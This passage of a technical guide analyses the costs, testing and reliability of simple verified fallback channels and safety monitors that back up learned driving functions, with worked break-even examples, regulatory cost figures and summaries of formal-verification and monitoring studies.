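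A lower speed limit would help the motorway assistant as well. A fallback that stayed within the cruise-control limits for deceleration and jerk could stop within the radar's range from about 100 km/h, allowing 0.6 seconds to confirm the obstacle and apply the brakes, and a margin of 5 metres. The driver would never experience an emergency stop for an obstacle that the radar detected at full range. But every 100 kilometres would take an hour instead of 50 minutes, and the fallback would still have to brake hard if a car ahead swerved and revealed a closer obstacle.

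Switching the assistant off in heavy rain or snow also prevents many false interventions, but it leaves the driver without help in the most demanding conditions. The fallback's guarantee does not cover the kilometres driven with the assistant off, so a team that compares crash rates with and without the assistant has to include them.

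## What it costs to build and when it is cheaper

People who call a simple fallback cheap do not all compare it with the same thing. An engineer may mean that it costs less to develop than the learned function it backs up. A project manager may mean that a learned function with a fallback costs less than one the team must prove safe without a backup. A customer might expect a car with the fallback to cost less than the same car without it, but the car with the fallback always costs more to build because the second channel adds parts and work without removing any.

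| What the manufacturer compares | Cheaper to build | Where the comparison matters |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback channel with the primary channel | Usually the fallback | Setting the budget for the second channel |
| Both channels with a primary channel certified alone | Depends on the number of cars and on how hard the network is to certify | Level 3, where nobody is watching the road |
| Both channels with a primary channel that has no backup | Always the single channel | Level 2, where the driver can act as the backup |

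The cost of adding a fallback is hard to compare with the cost of certifying the network alone, because certifying it alone may be impossible. If an approval authority would reject the network no matter how much evidence the carmaker provided, the carmaker needs the fallback to sell the function at all, and it can't be counted as a saving.

At level 2, the manufacturer can rely on the supervising driver and on the emergency brake that the car must have anyway. The realistic alternative is an assistant without a fallback channel, so the added safety has to justify the cost of the fallback.

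### What the money pays for

Most of the primary channel's budget goes into examples and tests. The fallback's budget goes into requirements, evidence and parts.

| Cost item | Primary channel | Fallback channel and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Large amounts of recorded driving, including rare scenes | Enough recordings to set thresholds |
| Labelling | Depends on what the network learns to output | Marking real obstacles, bridges and signs in radar recordings |
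| Training | Computing time for every version | None |
| Specification | Where the function works and what counts as good driving | An exact rule and time limit for every hazard |
| Proof | Out of reach for the whole function | Possible for the program, not for its sensors |
| Hardware | Cameras and a fast computer | Radar, a simple camera, a small computer and a separate power supply |
| Integration | Connection to the brakes and steering | Switchover, command limits and evidence of independence |
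| Road testing | Driving across the whole operational design domain | Mainly counting false interventions |
| After each update | Retraining and new driving tests | New tests of the two channels together |

Carmakers rarely publish what they spend on data, labelling or training for a single function. Totals for whole driving programmes are of little help because they also include test cars, wages and work on other functions. No price list matches this table item by item, but rough calculations with assumed prices show which items are likely to cost the most.

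Suppose a team pays $100 an hour for a recording car, its driver and data storage. Driving a million kilometres at 100 km/h then takes 10,000 hours and costs $1 million. If a stopped car appears in the lane once in 50,000 kilometres, the team gets only 20 examples, and collecting 2,000 would cost $100 million. Teams therefore stage such scenes on test tracks, simulate them or gather them from customers' cars. The fallback avoids this expense because its braking rule does not have to learn what a stopped car looks like.

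A network that copies human steering and speed, like the motorway assistant's, needs far less labelling than one that outputs a list of objects. The recording already contains the right answer, so people mostly have to label the scenes used for testing. For a network that lists objects, labelling a million images at ten minutes each and $12 an hour would cost $2 million, and part of that cost recurs whenever the network has to recognise something new.

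The proof of the seL4 kernel took 2.5 to 3 person-years per 1,000 lines of code, which gives a rough scale for verifying the fallback and monitor. If they had 2,000 lines and a person-year cost $200,000, the proof would cost $1 million to $1.2 million at that rate. The real figure could be lower because an operating-system kernel is probably harder to verify than a braking rule. Measuring the radar's errors on the road costs extra.

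Some costs hardly fall when there is less code. A team that develops 500 lines to ASIL D still has to show that its compiler and test tools are trustworthy, document its process and pay for an independent assessment. A fallback with 2% of the primary channel's code will therefore cost much more than 2% as much to build.

The primary channel can also be cheaper than it looks, because a carmaker can license a learned function or start from an open model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, and so share the development cost with other companies. The fallback's code can be reused across many car models too, but its stopping distances and steering limits have to match each car's brakes, tyres and sensor positions. A company that buys its network and builds its own fallback might therefore spend more engineering time on the fallback than on the network, even though the fallback is simpler.

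### What a higher ASIL costs

Parts with a higher ASIL are more reliable but cost more to develop, so commercially viable designs use few of them. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a design. Its monitors for sensors and driving functions need only a low ASIL, and its monitors for chips and operating systems need a medium one. If the main computers fail, a separate safety controller can manoeuvre the car using its own sensors. The main computers, which are the most complex hardware in the car, can therefore have a lower ASIL.

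The design, from the chip company NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, backs up the main channel with two simpler ones. The safety channel drives with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, and the emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. The emergency channel is about as cheap as a fallback can get, but it would not work for the motorway assistant, whose fallback has to keep steering until the car stops.

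Fu, Groote and their colleagues argue that their design costs less than triple redundancy, in which three full channels vote, as in the Boeing 777's flight controls, but they acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence on cost. Their argument is plausible, since two simple channels should cost less than two more copies of a complex one. But triple redundancy is very expensive, and few carmakers would choose it for a driver-assistance function. The design also needs a separate safety controller, safety sensors and a second network, so it could cost less than triple redundancy and still be expensive.

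The same team also used a computer to prove that a model of the switching logic meets five safety requirements. Road tests or simulation could not have covered every combination of faults. A proof can save money by exposing a mistake in the specification before anyone builds hardware around it, though it does not cover the finished car.

Researchers who use a program to find the cheapest way to distribute ASILs across a system need a cost for each level. They usually choose these costs themselves, in arbitrary units. A linear scale might set QM at 0, A at 10, B at 20, C at 30 and D at 40. An exponential scale might use 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The zero means that QM adds nothing to the cost of ordinary development.

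Whether splitting a level D requirement between two channels saves money depends on the cost scale. On the linear scale, every permitted split costs 40, the same as leaving the requirement whole. On the exponential scale, a single level D part costs 10,000 and two level B channels cost 200, but a level D fallback with a QM primary channel, the split best suited to a learned function, still costs 10,000.

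That conclusion ignores how small the fallback is. Suppose the primary channel has a size of 100 and the fallback a size of 2, and multiply each by the cost of its level:

| Arrangement | Linear scale | Exponential scale |
|---|---|---|
| Primary channel alone at level D | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both channels at level B | 2,040 | 10,200 |
| Fallback at level D, primary channel at QM | 80 | 20,000 |

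When the estimates account for channel size, both ways of splitting the requirement cost much less than a single level D channel on the exponential scale. The split with a level D fallback also costs much less on the linear scale. Which split is cheaper still depends on the scale, but this hardly matters for a learned primary channel, because it cannot meet level B. The figures cover only the extra software effort, not hardware or the evidence that the two channels are independent.

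The saving shrinks as the fallback grows. Increasing its size from 2 to 20 raises its level D cost tenfold on either scale. The switch between the channels stays at level D, so adding functions to it also reduces the saving.

### The price of a radar and a braking program

The best public guide to the cost per car comes from automatic emergency braking. In 2024, the US regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule that requires it on all new light vehicles, with tougher performance tests than most existing systems had faced. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* puts the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $23 per vehicle. Of this, $282 million pays for better software on every vehicle, and $72 million pays for adding radar as a second sensor to the 5 per cent of vehicles that lack the necessary hardware.

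Dividing $354 million by the average of $23 per vehicle gives about 15.4 million vehicles a year. The software then works out to about $18 per vehicle. The radars go into about 770,000 vehicles and cost about $93 each. The $23 average spreads the radar cost over all vehicles, so a team whose car lacks a suitable radar should budget with the $93 figure.

Neither price covers a complete fallback. NHTSA counted only the extra cost of improving a car that already had emergency braking, so its estimate leaves out the first radar or camera, the brakes and the original development work. It also leaves out the separate computer, power supply and lane-keeping function that the motorway assistant's fallback needs.

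The required performance also differs. In NHTSA's tests, the car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too. The system must also work at up to 145 km/h, but the tests do not require it to avoid a collision at that speed. A radar that passes the tests may lack the 150-metre range and the height measurement that the motorway fallback needs, and a better one will probably cost more.

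In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA assumed that software alone would be enough. Manufacturers and suppliers objected that some cars would need more hardware, and after a discussion with the supplier Bosch, NHTSA added the second radar to its cost estimate for one car in twenty. Small manufacturers raised a different problem. On a low sports car, the radar sits close to the road and picks up more noise, while the shape and material of the bumper can distort the measured direction. Engineering costs therefore vary by car, even if the sensor's price is the same.

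Recent test results suggest that even the revised figure could be too low. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology has progressed less than expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The motorway fallback also has to work at high speed. If an $18 software upgrade cannot fix these problems, more cars will need better sensors.

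A fallback costs less to build if it is planned from the start. NHTSA originally gave manufacturers five years to comply because changing hardware outside the normal design cycle would raise the cost significantly. A team that plans for a second radar early can reserve a place behind the bumper, a cable route and a fuse. Adding the radar to a finished car means redesigning parts that already work and repeating tests they have passed.

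### A break-even example

Development is a one-off cost, while hardware costs money in every car. If the pair saves S in development compared with a network certified alone, and its extra parts cost c per car, the two options cost the same after

N = S/c

cars. Below that number, the pair is cheaper. Above it, the extra parts have used up the saving.

The following development budget is invented. It assumes that the network needs much less safety evidence once a fallback stands behind it.

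| Development cost (invented) | Network certified alone | Network with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function and its safety evidence | $150 million | $85 million |
| Fallback and monitor | – | $10 million |
| Integrating and testing the pair | – | $5 million |
| Total | $150 million | $100 million |

The pair saves $50 million. If its extra hardware costs $60 per car, also an invented figure, the pair is cheaper up to about 833,000 cars. A manufacturer that builds 300,000 cars spends $18 million on the hardware and still saves $32 million overall, while one that builds two million spends $120 million on it and pays $70 million more overall.

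A cheap fallback therefore suits a small series better than a mass-market car. The manufacturer saves on development, and a larger production run spreads that saving over more cars. Over two million cars, it comes to only $25 per car. However, large orders can lower the price of parts. If the hardware fell from $60 to $25 per car, the break-even point would rise to two million cars.

Small design changes have a large effect on the result. In the table below, the fallback's development cost grows in proportion to its complexity. Sha's reliability formula supports this as a first estimate, because a program twice as complex needs twice the effort to stay equally reliable.

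| Change to the example | Development saving | Extra cost per car | Pair is cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $60 | 833,000 cars |
| The fallback needs its own radar at $93 | $50 million | $153 | 327,000 cars |
| The fallback becomes three times as complex | $30 million | $60 | 500,000 cars |
| The assistant also works on country roads, with a fallback three times as complex and $200 of extra sensors | $30 million | $260 | 115,000 cars |
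| The fallback becomes six times as complex | $0 | $60 | Never |

The original $60 is realistic only if the fallback can use a radar that the car already has. The motorway assistant may meet this condition, because its primary channel relies on a camera and the emergency brake may already have a suitable radar. In a car whose learned function also uses that radar, sharing it would save $93 but create a common cause of failure.

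Extending the operational design domain is the most expensive change in the table because it affects both terms of the formula. On a country road, the fallback must handle oncoming traffic, tight bends, junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so the team must add sensors and write more code. A primary channel that learns from data may cost less to adapt to the new roads than the hand-written fallback.

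A fallback can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. After some false interventions at bridges, the team adds a rule for bridges. Customers complain about stops in the left lane, so the team adds lane changes, then rear sensors to make them safe. Each addition is reasonable by itself, but by the time the fallback is six times as complex as it was originally, the whole saving is gone, along with most of what made the program easy to check.

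The least certain figure is the $150 million for certifying the network alone. If better verification tools cut it to $110 million and the other costs stayed the same, the saving would fall to $10 million and the break-even point to 167,000 cars. If the network could not be certified alone, there would be no break-even point, because the only alternative to two channels would be no product.

### Savings from later updates

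The example also assumes that the whole saving comes in the first version of the car, but it may come in later versions. In *Software Architecture for Reducing Testing Effort while Ensuring Safety*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Calleberg and Hagvall (2017) aimed to let developers change a self-driving vehicle's functions without recertifying its safety requirements each time. They reviewed the software patterns used for safety in such vehicles, combined them into a general design and applied it to an industrial case.

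Their design splits the vehicle's decision-making between a decision component, which handles passenger comfort and getting to the destination, and a safety component, which can override any action the decision component proposes. If developers change how the vehicle chooses a lane, they change only the decision component, and the safety component still blocks dangerous actions. A prototype gave promising results.

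Calleberg and Hagvall conclude that the separation later lets developers verify new functions faster and more cheaply, though it does not necessarily make initial development easier. This is more modest and more believable than claiming that a fallback is cheaper, because the first version needs both components, a clean boundary between them and tests of the two together. One industrial case and a prototype can show that the separation is workable, but measuring the saving would require following a product through years of updates.

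A later project by Chalmers and the Volvo Group took up the same idea. Chalmers' *High integrity system for ensuring safety of automated driving features* describes the project's assumption that a simple system that only prevents critical errors is easier to verify than a complex one that can do almost anything, and can stay unchanged for longer. The researchers hypothesized that developers could then release updates faster than if they repeated the full safety process each time.

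After each update to the network, the team has to test the network and fallback together again, even if the fallback's code and proof are unchanged. If the new version follows other cars more closely, for example, the car spends more time near the edge of the recoverable region and may brake much more often. Retraining can also change which stopped cars the network misses. If the new version is better at detecting cars in clear view but worse at detecting cars behind a van, its remaining failures may coincide more often with the radar's.

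Changes elsewhere in the car can also invalidate the evidence supporting the fallback. A heavier battery, new tyres or different brake software may lengthen the stopping distance, and a new bumper may affect the radar. The saving is therefore largest when the manufacturer updates only the network.

If the fallback does not reduce the cost of the first version in the invented budget, the manufacturer spends an extra $15 million on development and $50 million on hardware (833,000 cars at $60 each). If verifying an update costs $10 million for a network alone and $4 million with a fallback, each update saves $6 million. The manufacturer then recovers its $65 million after 11 updates, which takes less than three years at four updates a year.

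If testing the pair costs $8 million instead of $4 million, each update saves only $2 million, and the manufacturer needs 33 updates, or more than eight years, to recover the extra cost. For a series of 100,000 cars, the extra cost is $21 million, and four updates are enough to recover it if testing costs $4 million. A company that rarely updates its software might never recover the extra cost, even with a small series.

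### When the alternative is no backup

A level 2 manufacturer that could legally sell the motorway assistant without a fallback channel would save no certification costs by adding one. In the invented example, the fallback adds $65 million across 833,000 cars, or $78 per car. It would have to prevent enough harm to justify that cost.

The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $11.6 million in 2020 dollars. By that measure, the fallback would have to prevent about six deaths, or injuries of equivalent value, over the lifetime of the 833,000 cars to justify its cost. NHTSA expects the braking rule's requirements for vehicles ahead to prevent 124 deaths and 21,649 injuries over the lifetime of one year's new vehicles. Scaled down to 833,000 cars, that is about seven deaths and 1,200 injuries.

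The motorway fallback would probably prevent fewer crashes, because NHTSA's figures include rear-end crashes on all kinds of road and the fallback works only when the assistant is driving on a motorway. In a car that already meets the braking rule, the fallback can prevent only those crashes that the emergency brake would not. But drivers who trust an assistant may watch the road less closely, which causes crashes that are missing from figures based on ordinary driving. A manufacturer would need crash data from cars with such assistants to estimate both effects.

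The manufacturer, and eventually the buyer, pays the $78, but part of the benefit goes to people in other cars. A fallback that is worth its cost to society may therefore look like a poor investment to the manufacturer, unless the company also counts the recalls, lawsuits and lost sales that could follow a fatal crash.

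## Testing the pair and judging whether it is safe enough

How often the fallback works when the network has failed determines whether it prevents enough crashes to justify its cost. A team can measure this in four stages, starting with the fallback alone, since it is the only part simple enough to check completely. The team then adds one part at a time, so that if a test fails, the part added last is the likely cause.

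| Stage | What the team does | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fallback | Proves the braking rule and runs the code on every combination of readings | The program gives the right command for every reading | Whether the readings are correct and the tyres grip |
| 2. Monitor | Replays recorded drives with and without obstacles | How often the monitor misses a danger or reacts to none | Its error rates on roads and in weather missing from the recordings |
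| 3. Faults in the primary channel | Crashes, freezes, delays or falsifies the network's output | The switchover works within its time limit | How often the network fails by itself, and in which situations |
| 4. Whole car | Drives at dummy vehicles on a test track, then on public roads | Sensors, brakes, tyres and power supply work together | The rate of rare failures |

The first stage is feasible because the braking rule has so few inputs. Varying the car's speed and the closing speed from 0 to 36 m/s and the distance from 0 to 150 metres, all in steps of 0.1, gives about 196 million combinations. A computer that tests a million a second needs just over three minutes, whereas no computer could test every possible camera image.

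The last stage, track testing, is the most realistic but the least conclusive. If the car stops in time in all 30 tests, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about one time in ten.

### What a proof of the fallback assumes

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) formally verified a braking function much like the motorway assistant's in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their safety controller receives the acceleration that the main driving function requests, passes it on as long as the distance to the obstacle is above a minimum, and otherwise brakes fully. The minimum matches the RSS gap to a stopped car, with the longest time between two decisions in place of the reaction time. For the motorway assistant, which makes 20 decisions a second and brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum is 71.5 metres.

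Selvaraj and colleagues prove that the distance left is never shorter than the stopping distance. They show that this condition holds at the start, that it still holds after another cycle whatever the main function requests, and that a car that meets it cannot hit the obstacle. KeYmaera X, a program that accepts only valid proof steps, checked all three parts. Because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers and allows any request within the limits, it covers every network and remains valid after retraining.

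The method also exposed a mistake in a less cautious version of the controller, which used the acceleration actually requested instead of the highest possible one. The first formula for this version was wrong if the car stopped within a cycle, because it then treated the car as rolling backwards. For a car at 1 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² with a cycle of half a second, the formula gives a stopping distance of 6 centimetres, but the car needs 12.5. If the model had checked the car's position only at the end of each cycle, the prover would have accepted the wrong formula.

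*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two more modelling errors of this kind. In the first, obstacles in the model can move out of the way of a car that never brakes. In the second, the assumptions are so strict that the controller never has to act, so the proof doesn't show whether it works. The paper gives conditions that rule out both errors. An assessor can run a simpler test by deleting the braking command from the model. If the proof still succeeds, it is not evidence that the controller is safe.

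Even a sound proof holds only under its assumptions, and the main ones concern sensors, tyres and brakes.

| Assumption | If it is false at 120 km/h |
|---|---|
| The radar reports the obstacle while the car can still stop | A stopped car that the radar first reports at 50 metres gets hit at about 74 km/h |
| The tyres can deliver the full 8 m/s² | On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 69 km/h |
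| The car follows the braking command exactly and at once | With a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of the planned 0.2, it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h |
| The car never rolls backwards | The guarantee lapses on a steep, slippery slope |

The half-second delay is realistic. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues modelled how a car responds to acceleration commands in town. The car took 0.3 seconds to start reacting, then lagged behind the command by about another 0.2 seconds. An emergency brake may respond faster, so the team has to measure the delay on its own car.

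Published proofs treat these assumptions differently. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) analyses an emergency brake with the friction factor set to 1 and a negligible response delay. *ScenicProver* (2025) proves that the program always commands braking when the car ahead seems too close, and states as a separate assumption that the brakes then deliver a given slowdown with a probability of at least 99 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence. Supporting that figure would take 688 successful brake tests in a row, and up to one stop in a hundred could still fall short.

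The laborious part of a proof is finding the right condition to prove, which Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian did by hand. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) lists proofs that each took less than two minutes.

### Testing the monitor and injecting faults

Missed and false interventions need different recordings. To count misses, the team drives at dummy vehicles in many positions, in rain and at night, and checks that the monitor reacts in time. If it misses none in 300 approaches, its miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the approaches are typical of real ones. To count false interventions, the team needs ordinary driving. If a hundred cars each drive 300 hours without a false intervention, the rate is below one in 10,000 hours with the same confidence. The recordings used to set the thresholds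 cannot also be used for the test, because they would make the monitor look better than it is.

A monitor derived from a proof can still raise false alarms. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one in a racing-car simulator with a neural network driving. On an L-shaped track the car followed the centre line well, yet the monitor raised alarms, partly because the proof's model left out wheel slip and the steering corrections that drivers make in a slide. They added a second check that calculated where the car could be within a short time and triggered the fallback only if that area touched an obstacle or the track's edge. This check raised no alarm on the L-shaped track. On two other tracks, where the network alone ran off the road, the check triggered the fallback in time.

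In the third stage, the team breaks the primary channel on purpose. It stops the network's program, repeats an old command, delays commands by 0.3 seconds, reverses the steering or deletes a stopped car from the camera image. The list of requirements sets a deadline for each fault. If the program stops in a bend, for example, the fallback must be steering within 0.2 seconds.

The team should also break the connections between units during testing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers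 had failed. The designers had probably added that rule to avoid false alarms. Testing each unit alone would not have revealed the problem.

Fault injection covers only faults that somebody thought of. It also gives no failure rate, because the team chose when and how the network failed.

### Why road testing alone takes too long

Suppose a team wanted to skip the fallback and show by driving alone that the network fails dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours. ISO 26262 sets this target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, and it serves here as a yardstick. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving t hours without one is e^(−λt). For 95 per cent confidence, a network that only just misses the target must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, so

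t = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete the required driving, and at 120 km/h they would cover 36 billion kilometres. A single failure during the test would raise the required driving time to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. If the network is retrained, testing has to start again from zero.

Customers' cars collect hours much faster. A million cars that each use the assistant for an hour a day reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. These hours can confirm a safety claim after the sale, but they cannot justify the sale, because customers would already have been exposed to the risk.

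### A reliable channel and a "possibly perfect" one

Littlewood and Rushby's method needs far less testing. It grew out of work on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail in at most one in 1,000 demands (situations in which it must act). The second system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

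Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it would never fail on any demand, however long it ran. Nobody can be sure of this, so assessors give a probability that the channel is imperfect. Let

- p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand;
- p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

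P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the network misses one stopped car in 10,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the fallback has a flaw, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per demand. With one stopped car in the lane every 50,000 kilometres, or every 417 hours at 120 km/h, this comes to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, well below the yardstick.

It is valid to multiply the network's failure rate by the fallback's probability of imperfection, because whether a program has a flaw does not vary from scene to scene. Learning that the fallback has a flaw somewhere does not make the network any more likely to miss the next stopped car. The bound also allows for the worst possible overlap, since it treats a flawed fallback as failing every time the network does. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong, because both tend to fail in the same hard scenes, as Mosaic's planners did. Forrai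 and colleagues calculate the reliability of a two-channel system this way, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

Testing can support the first number. About 30,000 typical demands without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 10⁻⁴, which Littlewood and Rushby consider roughly the limit of what testing can credibly show. Encountering 30,000 stopped cars on the road would take 1.5 billion kilometres of driving, so the team has to simulate or stage most of them in realistic proportions. The second number is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby find values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. If the fallback fails even once in the final tests, the team can no longer claim that it is perfect and has to replace it.

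Mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong requirement, make the result less impressive. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for them and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. This raises the total from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which does not meet the yardstick. A better proof of the fallback would barely reduce the total.

The second is the radar. A braking program may be perfect, but a radar that sometimes misses a stopped car is not, so the team has to count its misses separately. If r is the share of the network's misses that the radar also misses, the bound becomes

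P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × (p_B + r)

If r is a quarter, as assumed earlier, the probability of failure is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, or one failure in about 12 million hours. The radar accounts for more than two thirds of that probability. Once the program is proved, the team gains most by reducing the number of cars that both channels miss.

Assessors also do not know the true values of p_A and p_B, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. If the network fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, the fallback's requirements may be wrong too. The term C is meant to cover such doubts, but Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) still treated this kind of dependence as an open issue. Littlewood and Rushby cite a cautious rule, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure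 that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 per cent sure that their product is below 10⁻⁸.

### A separate account for false interventions

The product applies only to missed interventions. The fallback's false interventions add to the network's unneeded braking. Littlewood and Rushby estimate them by multiplying the probability that the monitor has a flaw of this kind by the rate at which a flawed monitor raises false alarms. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that causes one false intervention every 28 hours, the average is one in 2,800 hours. No car would experience this average, because all cars have the same program and so either every car brakes needlessly once every 28 hours or none does. Counting false interventions over 30,000 hours on the road is more informative and is affordable.

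A monitor can also follow its specification and still do harm. In May 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor on board treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it reset the data connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while. A car's monitor could make the same mistake in a skid, when extreme readings are real and the driver most needs help. The test recordings should therefore include skids, emergency swerves and hard braking by the driver.

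### When more training made the car less safe

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a study from the University of Florence and City, University of London, found that assessing the pair with an old coverage figure can fail badly. Coverage is the share of the network's failures that the fallback catches. In the method they tested, the team measures coverage only once. After each update, it measures how often the new network fails and multiplies that by the share of failures the fallback missed in the original measurement.

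The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and five versions of a network that learned to drive in a city by trial and error, each saved at a different stage of training. The safety monitor was a hand-written program that tracked obstacles with a simulated lidar and triggered emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. The default traffic level was 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

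Terrosi and colleagues first ran each version without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it had braked earlier, the car might never have met the same danger, and the two runs would not have been comparable. The table shows crashes per kilometre for two of the traffic levels.

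| Version | Default traffic: network alone | Crashes prevented | With monitor | Twice the vehicles: network alone | Crashes prevented | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

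The monitor made every version safer. But version 5, which performed best without the monitor, crashed more often with it than version 2 did. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26 per cent fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 per cent more with it. Version 5 with the monitor also did worse than version 2 with the monitor at the other three traffic levels, though the difference in default traffic could be due to chance. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor could have prevented a crash, and those that remained were harder for the monitor too.

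Averaged over the four levels, version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Predicting this rate from version 2's coverage would have given 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

These numbers do not carry over to real cars. Even the best version crashed every two to three kilometres when it drove alone, and the top speed was 50 km/h. The monitor also could not cause accidents, because the researchers disabled its brake except before a crash. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps, and at ten steps a second, even the lower rate means 144 false alarms an hour. Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common, but its existence is enough to invalidate a safety case that assumes constant coverage.

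The same could happen to the motorway assistant, whose two channels both miss one stopped car in 4,000 in the earlier example. Suppose an update halves the network's misses from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but most of the cars it still misses are hidden behind vans, and the radar misses 60 per cent of all the cars the network misses. The two channels would then both miss about one stopped car in 3,300, so the update would make driving less safe even though it improved the network.

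After each update, the joint test has to measure how often the pair fails, and the team should release the new version only if that rate has not risen. Measuring this gets harder as the network improves, because failures become rarer. To distinguish a fallback that catches 75 per cent of the network's failures from one that catches 60 per cent with reasonable certainty, the team needs about 150 network failures from each version. If the network misses one stopped car in 1,000, that takes about 150,000 simulated or staged encounters per version.

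Forrai and colleagues see separate verification as a main benefit of a backup controller, because engineers can then try out new control software without additional certification. The proof does hold for any network as long as its assumptions hold. But the crash rate depends on how often those assumptions fail, for example because a car appears too late, and a new network can change how often that happens. Forrai and colleagues also note that a formal proof of how the two controllers interact is often missing.

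### Checking an unproven fallback while the car drives

Some fallbacks are too complicated to prove in advance, such as one that swerves through traffic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each of the fallback's plans during the drive instead. In every cycle:

1. The primary channel proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a complete plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill.
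3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the car executes the proposed command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the car continues with the last stored plan.

The car therefore always has a checked plan in reserve. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also meet this condition, so they prove in a second theorem that the primary channel always stays in control if the monitor and both controllers work as well as possible.

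The design was tested in simulation with controllers known to be unreliable. When 12 robots crossed a circle, the monitor rejected a plan ten times and no robots collided. In another test, 15 simulated F-16 fighter jets flew towards the centre of a circle. Two of them collided under the original neural-network collision avoidance. With the run-time check, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, against a limit of 1,500 feet. A margin of half a foot is safe only if the simulation predicts the aircraft's movements almost perfectly.

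The main difficulty on a road is that the car does not correct its steering while it carries out a stored plan, which is a fixed list of commands. If the car points one degree away from the planned direction at the start of an emergency stop from 120 km/h, it ends up 1.2 metres to the side, more than the 0.9 metres between it and the edge of the lane. The monitor can allow for such errors, but then it has to reject more plans. It also has to predict other traffic. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, which uses a run-time check on one-tenth-scale racing cars, assumes that an opponent keeps its speed and direction for a short time.

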